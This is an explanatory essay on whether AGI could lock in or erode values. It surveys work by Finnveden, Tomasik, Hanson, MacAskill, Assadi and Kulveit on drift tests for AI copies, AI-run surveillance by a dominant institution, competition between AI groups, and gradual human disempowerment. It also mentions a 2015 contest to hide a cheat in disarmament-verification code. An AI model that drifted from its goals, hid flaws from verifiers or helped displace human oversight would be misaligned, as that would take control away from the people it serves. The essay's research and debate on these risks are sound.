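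An institution could not fully test whether a verdict depends on the order of the arguments, because even ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders. It could try only a sample. If one order in a hundred leads to a different verdict, and each copy of the AI gets a random order, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 copies will dissent, and a 99 per cent chance with 500 copies. A dissenting copy would show that the verdict depends partly on the order, but not which verdict is right.

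Testing can spread value drift, because a tester who studies the arguments that changed a system may be changed by them too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm, and the institution could then reset the system and the other testers. With good enough tools for reading an AI system's internal workings, a supervisor might notice that a goal had changed without learning why.

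All of these tests use the original values as the standard, so they would protect a cruel founder's values as much as a kind one's. An institution could instead allow its values to change only through a few processes it approved of, such as voting or moral reflection. It would then need to tell good reflection from bad, which is harder than detecting change.

### A mistake that every copy makes

One reader of the essay raised a problem that none of these tests would catch. Suppose a civilisation has fixed the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, and the new arrangement produces something other than pleasure, but all the civilisation's AI systems accept it because they share a flaw in reasoning. The plan does not contradict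 the original values, because the systems still want pleasure. Fresh copies of the original approve the plan because they have the same flaw, and changing the order of the arguments makes no difference. The civilisation fills its territory with the wrong thing even though its stored values are intact.

Writing the goal more narrowly does not solve this. If the civilisation committed to one particular arrangement of matter, that arrangement might already be a poor one, and a different bad argument might persuade the systems to pursue it disastrously.

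A civilisation could protect itself by refusing to consider such arguments. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything like ethics or philosophy. Finnveden described this extreme caution in reply, but thought it seemed a bad idea. According to the essay, a value system that philosophy would show to be incoherent could still be stable if nobody were allowed to do the philosophy. An institution could also design simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them from everyone else, and if it had enough power, it could impose the same ban on the rest of the world.

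The ban would be hard to confine to philosophy. New technology often raises philosophical questions, such as what would count as using it safely, and a bad argument could influence each answer. An even more cautious institution could therefore halt technological development too, so that it never faced a case its founders had not considered. It would give up everything that progress might have brought, possibly including its own survival. If it halted development before it could leave the Earth, it would last at most until the planet's destruction in about seven or eight billion years. The same reader thought the important question was how much would be lost, because a lock-in that sacrificed 99 per cent of what the future could be worth would be technically feasible but still a terrible choice.

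Finnveden expects civilisations that care about being right to do better than this, because they could repeat their reasoning under many conditions, have many different people and AI systems review it, and take as long as they liked. That seems plausible for errors that some reviewers can see. But no amount of review would catch a flaw that all the reviewers share, so a civilisation would have reason to keep minds of different designs, even though minds of the same design are easier to keep loyal.

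### Whether a civilisation could preserve its goals

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers whether a whole civilisation could preserve its goals, and he is more doubtful than Finnveden et al. He accepts that agents have a strong motive to protect their goals, and borrows Stephen Omohundro's example of a book-loving agent that would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from making it enjoy burning books. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a civilisation might need to reach a permanent state only once, and he compares it to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it falls into a hole.

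Tomasik first questions whether a civilisation has a goal at all. Economies and ecosystems consist of many parts with their own aims, and a future society of AI systems might be the same. Its overall direction would then emerge from their interactions, and there would be no single place where anyone could lock it in. Computers are also easier to alter than brains. Tomasik thinks all human cultures share some values partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly, and nothing similar would restrain software. He expects advanced AI to speed up value drift unless there is a vigorous effort to prevent it.

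Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI system that rewrites itself a billion times without proving each change correct is bound to go wrong, because every change carries a chance of failure. If the chance were one in a billion per change, the system would have about a 37 per cent chance of making all billion changes without a failure. Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove changes correct in the learning systems that now seem most likely to lead to AGI, because their workings are often impossible to interpret. This calculation assumes that nobody detects and reverses failures, but an institution that checked each version against a stored original would reverse some of them. The institution could also stop improving its systems once they were good enough.

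Tomasik concludes that preserving goals looks "pretty hard", though clever solutions may exist. Even if a civilisation eventually manages it, he expects values to drift so much first that the preserved ones could be almost completely alien to people alive now. Life has existed for billions of years, he argues, so it would be very surprising if the values that finally lasted were those of twenty-first-century humans. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it should give way to specific evidence. No earlier species could copy a mind or restore an old one, so if people soon can, their position is unusual.

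### If reflection leads to the same place

*AGI and Lock-in* says that civilisations which think hard about ethics might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they began with. This could happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers discover. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents too far apart ever to meet may still have reason to take each other's values into account, because those who reason alike tend to choose alike. In either case, a civilisation could feasibly keep values of its own only by refusing to pursue some questions.

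In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik makes two objections to the hope that superintelligent AI will find the moral truth and act on it. He thinks the simplest account of the world includes no moral truth, and he asks why a superintelligence should care about one if it existed. He observes that plenty of brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway. So even if moral truths exist, a civilisation might discover them and carry on as before. This second objection has less force against evidential cooperation, which appeals to what agents already want.

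Reflection could make values stable without making them uniform. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a group that makes its society secure for a few decades while leaving its values open to change. Over hundreds of years of reflection, the group becomes more confident in its values and less likely to abandon them. There might be no date at which the values became locked in, and the final values would depend on the group's starting point unless all reflection leads to the same conclusions.

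### Minds that grow old without a body

Learning might also wear a mind out. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems". On Overcoming Bias, he recalls guessing that each em would become fragile after a few subjective centuries and have to be replaced by a copy of a fresh scan of a young human. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he put the limit at roughly one subjective century. A typical em would live through that in about a month, since by his estimate it runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

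Hanson bases this guess on a general hypothesis, which he defends in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?*. He thinks systems that adapt to their circumstances tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is not. The more content a system has fitted to its architecture, the harder the architecture is to change, until starting again is easier. He sees this pattern in firms, empires, legal systems, human brains and machine-learning systems, which usually learn a new field less easily after training in a different one.

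In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disagrees with Hanson. Lemire argues that if Hanson were right, heavily modified software should age faster than software that programmers leave alone, and he believes the opposite is true. His example is Linux, an operating-system core to which more than 14,000 programmers had contributed over 20 million lines of code. He considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers keep the code manageable by dividing it into modules, so that a fault in the sound, for instance, lies in a few thousand lines. Lemire attributes much of the mental decline of old people to physical damage that an AI system would not suffer, and he expects older AI systems to be better than younger ones at most things.

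Hanson replied that systems such as Linux last because they keep their core architecture and the problem they solve stays much the same. Lemire also chose his examples because they are still in use, and neither man measured how fast software ages. An exception that Hanson himself noted is a bigger problem for his argument. Species that can live in many environments seem to stay adaptable over enormous periods, so some adaptive systems avoid decay, though perhaps with serious drawbacks.

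If Hanson is right, minds that never died would still lose flexibility and retire, and replacing them would be a kind of generational turnover. Its effect on values would depend on where the replacements came from. New scans of people who had recently grown up would bring in new values, as births do now. If owners instead restored flexibility by reloading the same old scan every time, each replacement would start with the same values, and those values would have less time to drift because no em would stay in service for long.

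Resetting an em (an emulated human mind) to an earlier scan restores the flexibility it lost through learning, but the reloaded mind has to catch up on what has changed since the scan. Lemire describes a similar problem in ordinary software, which stops working when nobody updates it as the systems around it change. Suppose that an em stays flexible for 100 subjective years and that a reloaded scan needs 20 of them to learn about the present, leaving 80 useful years. Catching up takes longer as the scan gets older, and once it takes the full 100 years, the scan is useless as a worker. The owners would then have to scan somebody younger, redesign the mind, or keep the world from changing faster than an old mind could follow.

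## Changes in values through competition, technology and outside force

Suppose that two groups of AI systems hold different values, and that no system in either group ever ages, needs replacing or changes its mind. Each group starts with half of the world's resources, but the first group's holdings grow 1 per cent a year faster. The first group has 73 per cent of the resources after 100 years, 88 per cent after 200 years and more than 99 per cent after about 460 years. By then its values have almost all the influence over what happens in the world, even though no system has changed its mind.

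The second group would not necessarily become poorer. If its holdings grew by 1 per cent a year, it would be about a hundred times as rich at the end as at the start. It could still use its wealth as it liked, but it would have little say in decisions the two groups had to make together.

Cohort replacement moves a society's average in much the same way, by changing how much each group counts. But one group's holdings can outgrow another's without births or deaths, so ending generational turnover would not stop this shift. If the two groups start with equal holdings and the ratio of the faster group's holdings to the slower group's rises by a factor *g* each year, the faster group's share after *t* years is *g*^*t* / (1 + *g*^*t*). It reaches 99 per cent after ln 99 / ln *g* years. The table shows how long this takes for several growth advantages, and for a group that starts very small.

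| Growth advantage per year | Years to 99%, starting with half | Years to 99%, starting with a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 18,400 |
| 1% | 460 | 1,850 |
| 5% | 94 | 380 |
| 10% | 48 | 190 |

A group with a millionth of the world's resources would hardly show up in a survey, but if its resources grew 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, it would hold nearly everything within two thousand years. The weak point is the assumption that the lead stays constant, since few human groups have kept a constant lead for even a century.

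In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", which competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His examples include digital minds that their owners copy and modify to suit their work. If owners make more copies of the minds that concentrate best or most fear doing badly, those traits spread, even if each copy is identical to its original. Such minds might lose traits that do not help them compete, as the ancestors of whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might no longer be conscious.

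### Farming, printing and conquest

Assadi's main historical case is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities were larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than the people they displaced, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if given the choice. He presents competition as a plausible explanation, not an established one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add in *AGI and Lock-in* that farming brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy.

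Finnveden and his co-authors give printing as an example of a technology that changed which ideas could spread easily, and they credit it with a significant part in the rise of Protestantism. Printing changed values by persuading people, whereas farming spread largely through displacement.

Outside force can end a set of values much faster. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Sometimes a threat is enough. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

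| Case | How the values or practices in power changed | Could it happen among people who never aged? |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Farmers outnumbered and displaced foragers | Yes, if farmers still had more children |
| Printing | Protestants could reach and persuade more people | Yes, if adults can be persuaded |
| Crusade against the Cathars | Crusaders killed the people who held the belief | Yes |
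| Japan's return to guns | The government feared better-armed foreigners | Yes |

None of these pressures depends on ageing, and only the first depends on births. AI systems with fixed goals would be immune to persuasion but not to the other pressures. They could multiply by copying, as farmers did by having children, and an enemy could destroy their computers or threaten to.

### What technological maturity would and would not end

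Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that new technologies would stop changing people's values once society reached technological maturity. That seems right but incomplete, because maturity would also give competition time to finish changing which values prevail.

Assadi argues that modern life makes competition look weaker than it is. Rich countries can afford practices that put them at a disadvantage. His example, which he admits is controversial, is that many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He thinks this freedom may not last. If there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, population growth could eventually bring everyone back to subsistence, with nothing to spare for such practices. Technology also now changes so quickly that no practice stays advantageous long enough to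 take over. By the arithmetic above, a practice with a lead of 1 per cent a year needs more than four centuries to do so, which is longer than the industrial era has lasted.

If invention stopped, an advantage could last long enough to prevail. The values in power would then become stable, but competition would have selected them without anyone choosing them. Karnofsky distinguishes this from lock-in by a government that chooses what to preserve. He calls it "predictable competitive dynamics" and imagines a galaxy mostly populated by the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings, some of which do little except gather resources. His third possibility is a future that stays open and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately keep it so.

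### AI systems that compete equally well

Selection changes which values hold power only if some values help their holders gain resources or power, as they often do among humans. A committed pacifist makes a poor soldier, and a person who hates office work is unlikely to build a large company. But an AI system that valued peace could fight as well as any other if fighting would eventually bring peace. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests that AI systems might become equally good at gathering resources and power whatever their final goals, which would mostly stop some values from outcompeting others. The world's values might then stabilise by default if technology had also matured, humans no longer died of old age, and people could easily give AI systems any goal and keep it stable. Finnveden and his co-authors call this combination "not very unlikely".

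Equally able agents can still grow at different rates, because their values affect how much they spend. Suppose that two groups of AI systems start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything. The other reinvests four fifths and spends the rest on looking after frail people, because it was built to care about them. The second group's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year, and the first group will have 99 per cent of the total in about 480 years.

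The second group could avoid this by delaying its good works. Assadi reports an argument, which he traces to Shulman, that groups with unusual values could compete as hard as everyone else at first and pursue those values once they were safe from attack. This would work for a group that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, but not for one that wants to relieve the pain of people alive today, who would be dead by then. Even among equally capable systems, competition would therefore favour values that can be pursued later.

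### One dominant power

A single power could override competition. In the opening example, moving about half a per cent of the faster group's holdings to the slower group each year would keep both at 50 per cent. The transfer is small, but it requires someone strong enough to enforce it, and the enforcer's values then matter more than either group's.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a dominant institution as one with uncontested military and economic power, an unlimited supply of loyal AI systems, and the will to keep both. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow it. New technology might favour other values, but the advantage would have to be implausibly large for a powerless faction to overtake an institution that already controlled nearly everything. Its AI systems could do every essential job, so a strike would not hurt it, and they could watch anyone who might be dangerous.

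Watching everybody is far beyond present means. By their figures, renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses, or more, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Running one watcher day and night would have cost nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched, and there were only enough chips for a few million watchers. But they cite estimates that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, the cost would drop to about $2,400 a person each year in twenty years. They doubt that an institution would need to watch everybody, since it would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength or leaving for space without permission. Their main uncertainty is about computer security, since a single attack might do more damage where power is centralised.

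Such an institution would first have to arise. Assadi thinks national elites might gradually hand over power, or one country might outgrow the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and he suggests a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. That seems too high if "similar" means the same relative growth. Britain's output rose about 17.5-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same increase would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. That might still be enough for dominance, unless the others had nuclear weapons. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence.

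Several powers could also agree to restrain competition without a common ruler. Assadi's small-scale model is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. Licensed fishers there policed their own system, in which they drew lots for numbered spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. Countries have also managed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Large powers find it much harder to bind themselves, because the stronger side can always come back with new demands. One proposed remedy is for rivals to build AI systems together to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust code the other had helped write. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants tried to hide a cheat in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless to anyone reading it, but accepted objects containing very little nuclear material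 as warheads.

### Strong defence

If defending territory were always much easier than taking it, each society could ignore its competitors without being conquered, and no ruler or treaty would be needed. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean were once in this position. Farmers replaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but the sea protected the islanders' way of life until ships could reach them.

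On Earth, defences such as castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the defenders' advantage permanent, particularly in space, where star systems may be very hard to invade. Karnofsky gives the same possibility as one reason attacks between societies might end.

Karnofsky still thinks that, of the obstacles to lock-in, attack from outside is the one technology is least likely to remove. Technology might strengthen a government's hold on its own society, but its neighbours would have the same technology. Digital people in one state could threaten those in another just as humans do now. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that a rival of equal strength would be a problem, but their argument starts from an institution that has no such rival. They and Karnofsky therefore agree about Earth more than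 they seem to. Attack remains a source of change unless one side wins, all sides make a binding peace, or defence becomes overwhelming.

Strong defence would also preserve whatever distribution existed when it began. MacAskill observes that if star systems went to whoever arrived first, the groups with the most power at the start of space settlement could keep that power indefinitely, while an auction would favour the richest. Before the long peace, groups would compete for unclaimed territory, and the fastest settlers would gain the most. In a scenario Assadi takes from Hanson, agents that use resources only to copy themselves and claim more space gradually crowd out all the others.

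### How likely competition is to decide

Assadi turns these possibilities into a lower bound. If only a world government, strong coordination or strong defence could prevent an evolutionary future, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

with each later probability taken on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has an even chance, the result is 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, a person would have to give each of the three a chance of at least 78 per cent, or be nearly certain of one. Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. He adds that the figure should be lower if there is a significant chance that humanity will first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI systems.

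The bound also depends on the claim that nothing else could prevent such a future. If AI systems competed equally well whatever their goals, and were patient enough to reinvest equally, that would be a fourth safeguard. Someone who thought this likely could doubt all three of Assadi's safeguards and still think an evolutionary future improbable.

### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

In the 2022 review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that MacAskill's book mixes up two very different ways for values to stop changing. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and enforces its wishes. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable universe eventually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson argues that the immortality of AI systems doesn't bring about a takeover. He finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and adds that biologists until recently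 thought individual bacteria, which compete fiercely, were immortal.

A takeover therefore needs another cause. Hanson found only one in the book that seemed sufficient, a single AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. He also thinks that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same exception for aliens, but a billion years is long enough for its main claim.

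MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers the complaint by describing routes that don't need a sudden takeover by one machine, including treaties that AI systems enforce, countries that lock in their own values without ruling anyone else, and permanent defence. But he also expects one country or alliance to become far stronger than all others, and this still depends on AI capability growing fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about such fast growth will think this dominance less likely, but those doubts don't weaken the case for the other routes.

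Hanson also objected to MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill worried about the values that would win if nobody intervened, so he wanted norms against any country becoming too populous and a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. He acknowledged the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replied that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze values, and he guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition.

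Lock-in requires a group to keep both its aims and its power, but a party or company whose members never died could still split, lose influence or change its aims. Civilisations have never had much central control over their cultures, and obedient AI systems would not provide it if the wishes of the people they obeyed kept changing with the culture around them.

### Whether a world government would decay

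Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* uses Hanson's idea that adaptive systems grow fragile with age to consider the future of global governance. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. A reformer can sometimes reverse the process, as the emperor Justinian did when he simplified Roman law. Life on Earth as a whole keeps accumulating innovations, while individual organisms decay and die. Hanson asks whether global governance is more like an open field of competition, which renews itself, or like a single organism, firm or empire. He doesn't answer this, but wonders whether a very simple and modular government would be safer. He later added a reference to a 2023 study that found premodern states became more fragile with age.

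Assadi's evidence on firms only partly supports the analogy. The research he cites found that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die. A slow firm usually loses out to faster ones, but a world government would have no rivals and might decline for a very long time without falling. If it did fall, successor states would compete again. As Assadi points out, a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth.

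Finnveden and his co-authors would presumably reply that an institution could restore its AI systems to an earlier state. That would not necessarily repair the laws, contracts and supply chains that had developed around the systems, and problems in those are closer to what Hanson means by rot.

Hanson has since worried about the opposite case. According to *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, weak government may have been a large part of why past societies competed so much, and that competition weeded out harmful customs. Places with stronger government could manage with less competition, and their cultures could drift further into dysfunction. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on the same blog, Hanson admits that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values, which is close to what MacAskill fears.

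### Losing influence without a conqueror

Competition could also reduce the influence of human values, even if no group of AI systems tried to take power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. If AI systems did all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose the leverage they have from being needed.

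This could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insisted on human supervision would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals, so each would have a good reason to hand over a little more control. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the whole system could drift away from human interests even if every AI followed its instructions correctly. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

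They argue that selection, usually seen as a worry, has partly protected people from harmful customs and ideologies. These could always spread, but they needed people to carry them, and communities that adopted the worst of them tended to lose out to others. If AI systems came to create and pass on much of a culture, an ideology could ruin its human followers and still spread.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but lose their relative influence, from a severe one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. In the milder outcome, people resemble the second group in the opening example, who are a hundred times as rich but have almost no say. This outcome may be hard to notice because ordinary measures of prosperity would be rising.

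The argument is mostly conceptual, and its closest real example is the "rentier state", which gets much of its income from oil or similar sources and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to show how rulers can become less responsive. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that institutions established while a state still needs its people can outlast the need. No one knows how long they would last if no state needed its people.

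Taxing AI firms to support everyone would keep people fed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Ending old age would not restore their leverage over the state and might reduce it further, because a government with no use for human workers or soldiers would have to support the same people indefinitely.
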